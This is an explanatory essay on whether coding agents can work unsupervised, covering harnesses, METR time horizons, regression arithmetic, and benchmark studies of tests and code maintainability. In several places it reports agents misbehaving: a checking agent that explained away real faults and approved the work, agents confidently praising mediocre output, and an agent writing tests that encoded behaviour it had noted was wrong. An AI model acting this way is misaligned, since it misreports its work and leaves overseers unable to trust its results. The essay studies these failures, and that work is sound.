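# Test Suites, Modular Code and Whether Coding Agents Can Run Unsupervised

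## What it means to leave a coding agent unsupervised

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop until its output indicates that the task is done. The model only produces text, and a program around it turns some of that text into actions. When the output contains a request for a file, the program adds the file's contents to the model's input. When the output contains a command, the program runs it and returns whatever the computer printed. Earlier AI tools for programmers finished a line of code or answered a question, and the programmer did the rest. With an agent, a person can write one instruction, go away, and come back hours or even weeks later to software that is finished or only looks finished.

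In an unsupervised run, no person inspects or steers the agent's work between the instruction and the finished result. Whether to trust that result depends partly on the codebase, the project's source code, though arguments about trust tend to focus on how capable the model is and how often it errs. Codebases differ enormously. Some have thousands of automatic checks and clear internal boundaries, while others have neither, and no one still on the project remembers why the code works.

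### One small program

Suppose a public library charges 20 cents for each day a book is late, up to a maximum of 5 dollars. A few words of code can do the sum, in cents:

```python
def late_fee(days_late):
    return min(20 * days_late, 500)
```

A test runs this code and compares the answer with an expected one. One test could check that three days late gives 60, and another that a hundred days late gives 500. A test's oracle is whatever decides whether the output is correct. Here the oracle is a number somebody wrote down, but it could also be the library's old billing program, given the same input. Together, the two tests make up a very small test suite. Many teams have a service run the suite on every proposed change and block the changes that fail. They call this continuous integration, or CI, and use it mainly to catch regressions, which are changes that break behaviour that worked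 before.

Suppose also that the fee code is in its own module, a part of the program that other parts use only through a stated interface. This interface takes a number of days and returns a number of cents. The code that prints reminder letters uses the interface, so it doesn't need its own copy of the 20-cent rate. If it had one, every price rise would mean editing the rate in two places. Programmers call that kind of dependence coupling.

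Now the librarian tells an agent to give borrowers three days' grace. The agent finds the fee code, reads it, and replaces `days_late` with `days_late - 3`. It runs the suite, and one test fails because the fee for a book three days late is now 0 instead of 60. The agent correctly concludes that the test is based on the old rule. It changes the 60 to 0, runs the suite again, sees both tests pass and stops. The whole process is a loop of reading, editing, running the tests and observing the results. But the new code is wrong. The fee for a book one day late is now minus 40 cents, so the library owes the borrower money, and neither test covers that case.

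### How a harness keeps the loop going for days

That change takes a minute. A long-horizon task, which has many dependent steps and would take a skilled person days or more, runs into a limit that the library example doesn't reach. A model can only take into account a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every file it opens and every error message it triggers uses up some of that space. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the work loses coherence as the window fills, and that some models begin wrapping up early when they near what they treat as the limit.

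The remedy lies in the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, tests, instructions and a loop. A harness can compact the history by replacing the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, so that the same agent carries on. It can also reset, which means clearing the context window and starting a fresh agent with a written note of where the work stands and what comes next. Compaction keeps continuity but also keeps old confusion, while a reset removes the confusion but makes the new agent depend on the quality of the note. A cruder method, which developers call "Ralph Wiggum", uses a script to keep sending the agent back for another pass. None of this needs a human, which is why a run can last for days.

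A harness can also change how good the work is. An engineer at Anthropic gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request twice, for a program for making retro video games. Working alone, the model produced an application that looked right, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The other run used a harness with three agents: one expanded the request into a specification of 16 features, another built them, and a third clicked through the running program and filed bugs. The engineer could play a game made with that version, but the run cost more than twenty times as much. This is only one pair of runs, judged by the person who built the harness, and a second solo attempt might have come out better.

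### Four degrees of supervision

Under the closest supervision, a person approves every file edit and command before the agent carries it out. This is tedious, and someone who has approved two hundred commands probably isn't reading the next one closely. More commonly, the agent works alone for a while, and a person reviews each change before it goes into the main code.

In an arrangement looser than either of these, nobody reads the code as it arrives, but someone watches the run and adjusts the harness when things go badly, for example by rewriting an instruction or adding a test. In the loosest arrangement, the only one that is unsupervised in the strict sense, a person gives the instruction and sees only the result.

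Many runs that people call autonomous are really watch-and-adjust runs. The game maker is an example. The engineer at Anthropic wanted complete applications without human intervention, and the builds ran by themselves, but the checking agent worked badly at first. It would find a real fault, generate reasons why the fault didn't matter, and approve the work. So the engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, rewrote its instructions and ran it again, for several rounds. The final build therefore relied on the engineer's judgement, built into the harness. That may well be the best use of a supervisor's time, but it makes the final run poor evidence of what happens when somebody uses the same set-up on a different sort of project and leaves it unsupervised. What people did to the harness while the agents worked also matters when judging the field's showpieces, including the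 compiler that a team of parallel agents wrote and the port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust.

Company statistics need similar care. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Claude "led" 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. OpenAI's September report on its internal agents, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

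### What the absent supervisor would have done

A supervisor's most obvious job is to notice errors. Anyone at the library desk would spot a fee of minus 40 cents. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 real sessions in which users corrected, interrupted or otherwise pushed back in 44% of turns. Only 44% of the code the agents produced ended up in the changes users saved. Leaving an agent unsupervised therefore removes a great deal of intervention, though it can't all have been error-catching. Some users will have changed their minds, or worked out what they wanted only after seeing something else.

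The supervisor's next job is to know what the code is meant to do. The librarian's instruction doesn't settle whether the fine for a book five days late covers two days or all five, and neither does the test suite until someone writes the answer down. A person nearby can answer in a sentence. Bhati also describes a Microsoft study of 19 developers who worked through 33 real issues with an agent. They resolved about half, and did better when they collaborated in increments than when they handed over the whole issue at once. One plausible reason is that working in small steps gives developers more chances to explain what they want.

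A supervisor also keeps the design coherent. If the agent had put the grace period in the code for reminder letters as well as in the fee module, every letter and fee might still be correct and every test might pass, but whoever next changed the grace period would have to find both copies. One such choice does little harm, but an agent that works unsupervised for a week makes hundreds of them, and nobody is there to question them.

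In an unsupervised run, the model also decides when to stop, and the evidence on its judgement is not encouraging. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports results from 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, and an external oracle found that it had solved 44% of them. The engineer at Anthropic similarly saw that agents that had to evaluate their own work praised it confidently even when a human observer could see that it was mediocre. Deciding when to stop also includes deciding when to give up. A person can look at a run on its fortieth attempt and conclude that the task as stated is impossible or not worth the cost.

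### How long agents now work alone

The running time of an agent says little, since an agent can be busy all day and achieve nothing. In October 2026 OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, The Rundown AI reports, and that figure measures activity only. Task length in human time is more informative. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its test tasks and then fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out. One can write the curve as

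P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced this measure, h was around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By March 2026 it was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the benchmark had almost run out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models. The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the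 human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). For instance, METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the evaluations useful.

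Horizons are shorter on real work. The best available figures are OpenAI's, reported by The Rundown AI, on how often agents finished tasks delegated by OpenAI researchers without anyone stepping in. The success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the gain may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period.

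Fitting METR's curve to the October figures, using the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, gives a β of about 0.66 and a 50% horizon, h, of a little over two hours. But few people would leave an agent unsupervised with only a 50% chance of success. The task length at which success reaches 80% is h × 4^(−1/β), or roughly 16 minutes.

Two data points can't support much precision, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reaches a similar result. It converts scores on a general index of AI capability into METR-style horizons and gets 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the one on Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The exact minutes deserve little weight, because *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of 228 tasks and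 26 AI systems, found that between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were barely harder for the AI than shorter ones. An 80% point in this range could therefore easily be somewhere else. Real requests can also be vague or impossible, which lowers success rates for reasons unrelated to the agent. Even so, the gap between hours and minutes is too large for these problems to explain entirely. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six current models on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

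### The question for a fixed model

So the same generation of models looks reliable for many hours in one setting and for minutes in another. How much of a given model's reliability comes from the codebase?

There are reasons to think that how well an agent works unsupervised depends a lot on the system around the model, including the codebase. Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works and a good deal of practitioners' evidence, and concluded that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. METR has noticed that agents do better on a benchmark called MirrorCode than on its own older tasks, and has speculated that this is because MirrorCode's specifications are precise and checkable. But it has also speculated that companies already train their models on similar tasks, in which case the codebase would explain less of the difference. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time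 horizon* graded METR's tasks on a range of properties. It found no clear sign that checkability matters, and found it hard to describe what agents are good at in terms of anything simple and measurable.

Benchmark tasks differ in too many ways at once to show whether tests and modular code make it safer to leave an agent unsupervised. A cleaner comparison would keep the model and instruction fixed and vary the code. For example, researchers could repeatedly ask the same agent to add a three-day grace period for late fees to two library systems, one with two tests and the daily rate copied into nine files, and the other with two thousand tests and a single fee module. They could then count how often the changed code in each system calculates a negative fee, which would mean the library owes the borrower money.

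## How a test suite takes over part of a supervisor's work

In that comparison, the library with two thousand tests would give the agent some of the help a supervisor would have provided. The tests would expose many of the agent's mistakes and give it a clear point to stop. They would also record every decision about fines that somebody had written a test for. They would do little to improve the design, because a program that repeats the daily rate in nine places can still pass all its tests.

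### What the tests do during a run

A failing test gives the agent a task. Before asking for the grace period, someone at the library could write one test that expects no fine for a book one day late and another that expects a fine of 40 cents for a book five days late. The old code fails both, and the agent has to make them pass. The five-day test specifies that the fine covers two days rather than all five, and the one-day test would have caught the fine of minus 40 cents.

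Failing tests can be used to split months of work into smaller tasks. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had agents update 100 old versions of Python projects, which were an average of 233 days of development behind the newer versions. One agent checked which of the newer version's tests the current code failed, worked out why, and wrote at most five requirements. Another agent implemented them, and the cycle repeated up to 20 times.

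Anthropic has used a similar list to have an agent build software one feature at a time. The list was a file with flags showing whether features passed their tests, according to AI Engineer (2026), which runs developer conferences. After a context reset, a new agent can read the flags to see what is left, so it depends less on the quality of the previous agent's notes.

Passing tests protect finished work. If a later change breaks something a test checks, the test fails and CI can block the change. An agent needs this protection more than a person does, because after a reset it no longer has the conversation in which it wrote the earlier code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests, each made in a fresh conversation and building on the code left by earlier requests. One agent, running on GPT-5.6, had to extend a feature it had just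 added. It looked through the project's history, concluded that code so new had no established behaviour to preserve, and redesigned the feature. The redesign broke two tests from the earlier request, but the agent couldn't see those tests, so it carried on.

A run can end when every test passes. The alternative is to rely on the model's judgment that the work is finished, which can depend on unrelated things, such as how full its context window is. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that harness rules built around such weaknesses become outdated as models improve. A rule that the run continues until the tests pass should stay useful for longer, since it doesn't depend on how a particular model behaves.

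But the rule barely helps if the agent writes the tests itself. In the twenty-request chains, agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. An agent that has misunderstood a request will usually write the same misunderstanding into its tests. The oracle therefore has to come from somewhere other than the agent, and even then the tests may have gaps or the agent may game them.

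### The arithmetic of a long run

Suppose an agent makes *n* changes, each with a chance *p* of breaking something, and the suite catches a share *c* of the breaks. Then

expected breaks that escape = n × p × (1 − c)

P(no break escapes) = (1 − p × (1 − c))^n

With 500 changes and a 4% chance of a break each time, 20 breaks are expected. A suite that catches 95% of them lets 1 through, and one that catches 60% lets 8 through. The chance that none escapes is about 37% with the better suite and 0.03% with the weaker one. The gap between the suites widens with the length of the run:

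| Changes | No tests | Suite catches 60% | Suite catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44% | 72% | 96% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% | 82% |
| 500 | almost 0 | 0.03% | 37% |

*Chance that no break escapes, if each change has a 4% chance of causing one.*

If someone leaves an agent alone for twenty changes with the weaker suite, usually no break will go undetected, and they may conclude that the suite is good enough. For 500 changes, it almost certainly isn't. Even the 95% suite falls short, because a suite would have to catch about 99.5% of breaks to give a 90% chance that none goes undetected over that many changes.

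The 4% is realistic for current models. Cuadron and Gupta ran ten of them on 280 chains of requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. When a run was still free of errors, the chance that the next request introduced one was about 3% for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, and 6% for the weakest, Claude Opus 4.8. The rate did not fall as the chains went on. At a constant rate, Opus 5.5 would be expected to complete 56.8% of chains of 20 requests without an error, and it completed 55.7%. For every model, the prediction was within three points of the result. These errors include requests that the agent failed to carry out. Only between a third and a half of first errors broke something that had worked, so 4% is reasonable for all errors but high for regressions alone.

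The arithmetic also wrongly assumes that breaks are independent. When two models both failed somewhere in the same chain, their first failures came at the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% if failures were independent. This clustering doesn't change the expected number of escapes, but it spreads them unevenly, so more runs have no escapes than the formula predicts, and the bad runs have more. A suite's gaps cluster too. If no test covers the reminder letters, for example, every break in them escapes.

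Errors also lead to further errors, which is a more damaging kind of dependence. Requests on top of broken code failed about twice as often as requests on clean code, partly because the requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. To allow for that, Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' own code, and the models still failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. If the first escaped break doubles the rate of later ones, the expected number of escapes over 500 changes rises from 1 to about 1.4 with the better suite, and from 8 to about 15 with the weaker one.

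The other assumption is that the agent repairs every break the suite catches. When agents got no feedback, only 14 to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again. In one round of repair, agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when told only that verification had failed, and a quarter to a half when told which test had failed. If an agent repairs half the breaks the suite catches and continues without fixing the rest, 10.5 of the 20 breaks would stay in the code with the better suite and 14 with the weaker one, so most of the advantage of good tests would be gone.

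For this reason, it matters a great deal whether the harness only reports a failing test or also blocks the change that caused it. If it blocks a change that the agent can't fix, the person who comes back after a week finds a program with a missing feature, which is much better than a damaged program.

### SWE-Maintain: the same task on two histories

Later work might go badly because errors persist in the code, or because agents write code that is awkward to build on even when it works. Tests can deal with persistent errors but may do nothing for awkward code. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, designed a benchmark called SWE-Maintain to distinguish these two causes.

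It has 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories, each a sequence of three real maintenance tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the code as the developers left it after the earlier tasks and once from the code as the agent left it. The instruction, model and tests are the same, so any difference in results shows the effect of the starting code. Pan and colleagues also replayed the developers' changes in order and checked that all earlier tests kept passing, except where a developer had deliberately changed the behaviour. If an earlier test fails in an agent's run, the agent's code must be the cause.

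The experiment covered five coding systems with two models each, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and they did worse in all ten combinations of system and model. On the first task, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the result. The 5.6-point gap grew to 14.0 points when an attempt counted as successful only if all earlier tests also passed.

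The important result comes from splitting the pairs by the state of the agent's own code at the start of the task:

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Difference in new tasks solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass, from developers' code | The same, from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
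| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% | 56.6% |

In about two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's own code already failed earlier tests before the new task began. Only 1.9% of the attempts that started with these inherited test failures ended with every test passing. In the remaining third, the disadvantage disappeared. After Pan and colleagues removed the few tasks that earlier changes had already solved or that they couldn't evaluate, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1. This interval includes no difference but rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point.

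Part of the 14-point gap comes from the definition of failure, because an attempt that starts with a failing test and doesn't fix it counts as a failure however well the agent does the new task. The 5.6-point gap is better evidence that broken code hinders the agent, because it reflects only results on the new task. About nine-tenths of that gap comes from the pairs with inherited failures.

In one of the episodes, an agent had to let a program read text from a string. Its solution dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. The agent's next task was to make another part of the program accept strings. It succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it found its earlier line-splitting code, used it as a model, and failed for the same reason.

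### How far SWE-Maintain's result goes

The agents never saw the tests, and nobody asked them to repair earlier work. The 1.9% therefore measures how often agents happen to fix faults they don't know about, not how often they fix a failing test they can see. SWE-Maintain shows the harm done when agents work without a test suite, but leaves open how much of that harm a visible suite would prevent.

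The models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were also weak by current standards, and the best combination solved 53% of the first tasks. Many inherited failures are therefore just tasks that the model couldn't do. In 28% of cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. A stronger model would start fewer tasks from broken code, so the average gap should shrink, though any failures it did inherit might hurt just as much.

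The median repository has 1,744 lines of Python, and the median developer change touches 17 lines in one file. Design problems have little chance to appear over three tasks in programs this small. The difference in new tasks solved grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third, which suggests that it would be larger in longer sequences, but two measurements are too few to establish a trend.

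Even here, code that passes all earlier tests can cause failures later. In one episode, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, a newer version of the language. The developer's fix covered the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that its task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, the project's developers had added code that relied on the file-wide fix, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version, in code unrelated to the request.

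### What longer chains and stronger models add

Other benchmarks find much larger losses. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) groups 304 bugs from 54 Python projects into chains, most of them three bugs long. Seven models fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the developers' fixes for earlier bugs were in place, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own fixes. The two rates were about the same for the first bug in a chain, so the loss came entirely from the agents' earlier work. Letting the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next raised the rate only to 36.9%. Where Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to a particular file, an earlier change had left something out about nine times as often as it had changed too much. This fits the results from SWE-Maintain, where the main problem was also unfinished or broken work.

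*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used bigger steps and larger projects in five languages. Each of the 98 tasks was a group of related changes, and the score combined how much new behaviour the agents delivered with how much old behaviour they preserved. Models scored over 80% on isolated tasks and at most 38% when they had to build on their own work. The agents delivered new features at a nearly steady rate while regressions accumulated. *SWE-Chain* (2026), where each task is a whole release of a package, reports that agents delivered 44.8% of the required behaviour on average.

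In SWE-CI, agents had a list of failing tests to work from, but most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. A list of failing tests is evidently not enough to prevent regressions. SWE-CI's loop did not reject changes that broke passing tests, as CI does when it can block changes.

These four benchmarks used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Better models have not made the problem go away, according to the best check, Cuadron and Gupta's chains. The ten models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but on average they left everything working at the end of only 51% of chains. Opus 5.5 did so on 67%.

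The same experiment supports SWE-Maintain's claim about code that passes its tests. When all the earlier requests had passed, the eleven models scored about one point lower on average on agent-written code than on human code, and no model lost as much as four points. Three of the differences were too large to be explained by chance, so the loss is small but probably not zero.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. The study removed the bodies of some functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them until the existing tests passed again. The agent then tried to resolve a real issue on either its own version or the original. Its success rate was lower on its own version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 13.1 points. In the other four, it was equal or higher. The models were a generation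 or more older, and each ran only once per task. But the largest drop was on a benchmark of professional codebases with changes across several files, which SWE-Maintain barely covers.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Patel and colleagues examined the cases where only one version led to success, and the clearest signs of trouble were small differences in how the agent's code checked its inputs and handled errors. Standard measures of complexity explained little. Two programs can pass the same tests and still treat a malformed date differently, and the next task may depend on that difference. So agent-written code that passes every test is a good foundation for the behavior the tests cover, at least over a few tasks. Gradual decay in the code's structure could matter more over hundreds of changes.

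### What changes when the agent can see the failures

If inherited failures are the main problem, repairing them promptly should solve it. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with five models by telling the agent after a mistake that verification had failed and giving it one chance to repair the code. After a successful repair, the next request failed between 3% and 12% of the time, about as often as on code that had never been wrong. After an unsuccessful repair, it failed between 23% and 31% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of repair, because the agents probably fixed the easier mistakes. In the full set of chains, one such message after every failed request raised average completion from 51% to 59%. But the agent knew only that something was wrong and had to guess what to change, and in 3 to 9 percentage points more of the chains it broke something that had been working.

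Test output is more informative because it names the failed check and usually gives the expected and actual values. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, also received the bare message repeatedly, for up to eight rounds. A single message naming the failing tests achieved as much as about three rounds of the bare message.

A large suite can take too long to run after every edit, so the agent also has to know which tests matter. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, gave a small open model a map from each source file to the tests that depend on it. On 100 real issues, the share of previously passing tests that its changes broke fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. Telling the model to write tests first, without giving it the map, raised the share to 9.94%. The improvement with the map depends heavily on two issues, which account for 390 of the 407 fewer broken tests, and on one of them the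 agent with the map made no code changes. The share of changes that broke at least one test did not fall.

Tests can also fail when the code is correct, for example because a network connection was slow. Cuadron and Gupta simulated this by rejecting correct work at random. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, while rejecting one in two erased most of the gain from the feedback. An occasional false alarm is therefore tolerable in an unsupervised run.

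In the same study, review by a second agent was an unreliable substitute for a good test suite. When ten models judged finished code without running the hidden tests, the lenient ones accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. Running the hidden tests took about 17 seconds and cost roughly a tenth of a cent in computing. That cost excludes the work of writing the tests, which the projects' own developers had already done in these benchmarks.

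## What test suites miss

The arithmetic for long runs depends on *c*, the share of an agent's mistakes that the test suite catches. Nobody can measure *c* directly, because that would require a list of every mistake the suite missed, so teams use substitutes. The most popular is coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. A suite can have 100% coverage and still miss obvious mistakes.

### One function and three test suites

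After the agent repairs the negative fines, the library's fee code might look like this:

```python
def late_fee(days_late):
    chargeable = max(days_late - 3, 0)
    return min(20 * chargeable, 500)
```

One test checks that a book two days late costs nothing, and another that a book a hundred days late costs 500 cents. Each test runs both lines, so coverage is complete. Then an agent working on something else changes the daily rate from 20 to 21. Most borrowers with a fine now pay too much, but both tests still pass, because the book two days late has no chargeable days and the book a hundred days late reaches the 500-cent cap at either rate.

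Coverage also doesn't measure how strictly a test checks the result. Suppose a book is one day late and the correct fine is 0. A test that only checks that the function returns a number accepts the old fine of minus 40 cents. A test that checks that the fine isn't negative rejects minus 40 but accepts 20. A test that checks that the fine is 0 rejects every wrong answer. All three tests run the same lines and differ only in the strength of their oracle, the check that decides whether a result is correct.

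Mutation testing measures the choice of inputs and the strength of the oracle together. A tool inserts one small fault into a copy of the program, runs the suite on it and records whether any test fails. Programmers call the faulty copy a mutant and say that a failing test kills it. The mutation score is then

mutation score = mutants killed / mutants tried

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) studies how well developers test agent harnesses. It uses coverage to measure how much code the tests exercise and the mutation score to measure how well they detect faults. A tool could make eight mutants of the fee function by adding one to each of the four numbers, changing the minus to a plus, changing the multiplication to an addition, replacing `max` with `min`, and replacing `min` with `max`.

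| Tests | Coverage | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days and 100 days each return some number | 100% | 0 of 8 |
| 2 days gives 0, and 100 days gives 500 | 100% | 6 of 8 |
| The same two tests, and 5 days gives 40 | 100% | 8 of 8 |

The suite with two exact checks misses the changed rate and a grace period of four days instead of three. One more test, with an input between the extremes, catches both.

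A mutation score is a fair estimate of *c* only if the inserted faults resemble the agent's real mistakes, and some real mistakes have no equivalent among inserted faults. If the librarian also wanted children to pay nothing and the agent left that rule out, there is no line for a test to run or a tool to alter, so line coverage and the mutation score both stay at 100%. The ChainSWE bug chains showed that agents often leave things out.

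So a suite is comprehensive only if at least one test fails whenever the program breaks a requirement, including one that nobody has implemented yet. Few teams know how close their suite comes to this. Even mutation testing, which checks it only partially, is slow because the suite has to run again for each mutant. The hidden tests in Cuadron and Gupta's chains took 17 seconds a run, and at that speed 120 mutants would take 34 minutes.

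### Tests that agents write without being asked

On ordinary projects, agents often write no tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests, or proposed sets of changes, that five coding agents made to open-source Java and Python projects. Of the pull requests that changed the program itself, 50.4% included no test changes. In the merged pull requests that the researchers could build and measure, the projects' existing tests ran only 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python.

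When agents changed the tests, average coverage of the changed lines rose from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But coverage rose in only 36% of these Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. Of the Java pull requests without a gain, 42% already had full coverage. In the rest, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. Three-quarters of the Python pull requests without a gain contained new tests, but those tests exercised other code.

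The largest gap was in error-handling blocks, where the tests never ran 81% of the new Python lines. A fault there can go unnoticed for months, because the code runs only when something else has gone wrong.

These figures count the lines that run during tests, regardless of what the tests check. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined the checks, or oracles, in 86,156 sets of changes that agents had made to test files. They counted an oracle as strong if, for example, it compared a value with an expected one, and as weak if it only confirmed that a result existed. In 80.2% of cases, the oracle was weak or there was none.

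The 80.2% figure is probably too high, because Banik and colleagues' program searched only the lines an agent had added. A small edit to a file full of good checks could therefore count as having none. New files are a fairer sample because the agent wrote all of their contents. The share of new files with strong oracles ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The agents also date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they are several generations old.

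### What current models do when someone asks for tests

Newer models do much better on explicit instructions. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley et al., 2026) deleted the human-written tests from 240 Python, C++ and Rust projects of up to 10,000 lines each, then told three agents, running on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, to write new ones. On average, each agent's suites killed more mutants than the human-written suites had.

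Their lead was smaller on larger projects. On projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex's suites were about as good as the human ones, and only Claude Code's were still far better. Claude Code achieved this largely by writing more than seven times as many tests as the human developers had. Some of its tests were effectively empty, because they still passed after the researchers replaced every function body with a stub that did nothing.

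The agents in this experiment could run the existing code and record what it returned as the expected answer. A test made this way catches regressions, because it fails when the behaviour changes, but it can't show that the behaviour was wrong to begin with. Pasternak and colleagues read the logs of 675 Codex runs and found that in 11% of them the final test suite contained a faulty oracle, meaning a test that expected the wrong result. In some of those runs, the agent had noted that the program's behaviour was a mistake and then written a test that required it.

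An agent building something new has no working code to copy answers from. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested this case by giving agents only a written specification for each of 165 applications. Each mutant breaks a single requirement, so the score comes close to measuring whether a suite is comprehensive. The reference suites kill every mutant, so a perfect score is possible.

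The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, killed 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra killed 50.1%, and the other four models killed fewer than 40%. The tests were mostly correct, since 96% of those from Opus 5 passed on the reference program. The models could also build the software. Programs that Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote from the same specifications passed about 92% of the reference tests. The agents were bad at choosing what to test. Also letting them run the finished program did not change their scores.

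In one example, the specification required a command to accept several files, and the mutant ignored the second file. A test in Opus 5's suite caught the fault by running the command with two files. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite tested the command with one file, which was a valid test, but the mutant passed it.

If *c* were 55.5%, about 9 of the 20 breaks expected in a run of 500 changes would escape. Fewer would probably escape in practice, because these mutants are unusually subtle. Almost three-quarters of them fail exactly one reference test, out of a median of 679, while a careless edit to a real program often breaks several tests at once. More effort also helps, as GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 31.3% at the lowest effort setting to 46.5% at the highest one tried. A coding agent built the reference suites from the developers' own tests and the behaviour of the finished program, so agents can produce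 strong suites when they have good tests to extend. Their job is much harder in a project that has no tests.

### Programs that passed their tests and didn't work

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) followed agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 as they wrote versions of ten well-known Unix utilities. The agents turned each utility's manual into a checklist and a test suite, wrote the program in C and revised it until the tests passed, and then audited it in fresh contexts. A person resolved anything unclear in the manual.

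The new version of `less`, which shows text one screen at a time, passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests even though eleven of its options did nothing. The program read and stored each of these options but never used it. Some tests checked only that the program accepted an option without an error. Four rounds of audits also missed the problem.

The new `make`, a tool that builds software from source code, did worse. It passed all its agent-written tests and more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers found the gaps by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL and FFmpeg. Repairing `make` took about another week. Human-written tests weren't a complete safeguard either. The original project's suite, the agents' own tests and four audits all missed that the new `grep` lacked an option.

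The same programs were hard to crash. Shafique and colleagues ran the original and new versions on random input and found 19 distinct crashes and hangs in the human-written originals and 5 in the agents' versions. A crash is a failure whatever the correct output is, so a tool can search for crashes without being given the correct output. But to detect that an option of `less` does nothing, somebody has to write a test that states what the option should do.

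### Telling an agent how to test

Programmers often try to get better tests by telling coding agents how to write them. One popular instruction is to use test-driven development (TDD), which means writing one failing test, adding just enough code to make it pass, tidying up and repeating. The developer Simon Willison recommends TDD in *Red/green TDD* as an excellent fit for coding agents because it guards against code that doesn't work and code that nobody needs.

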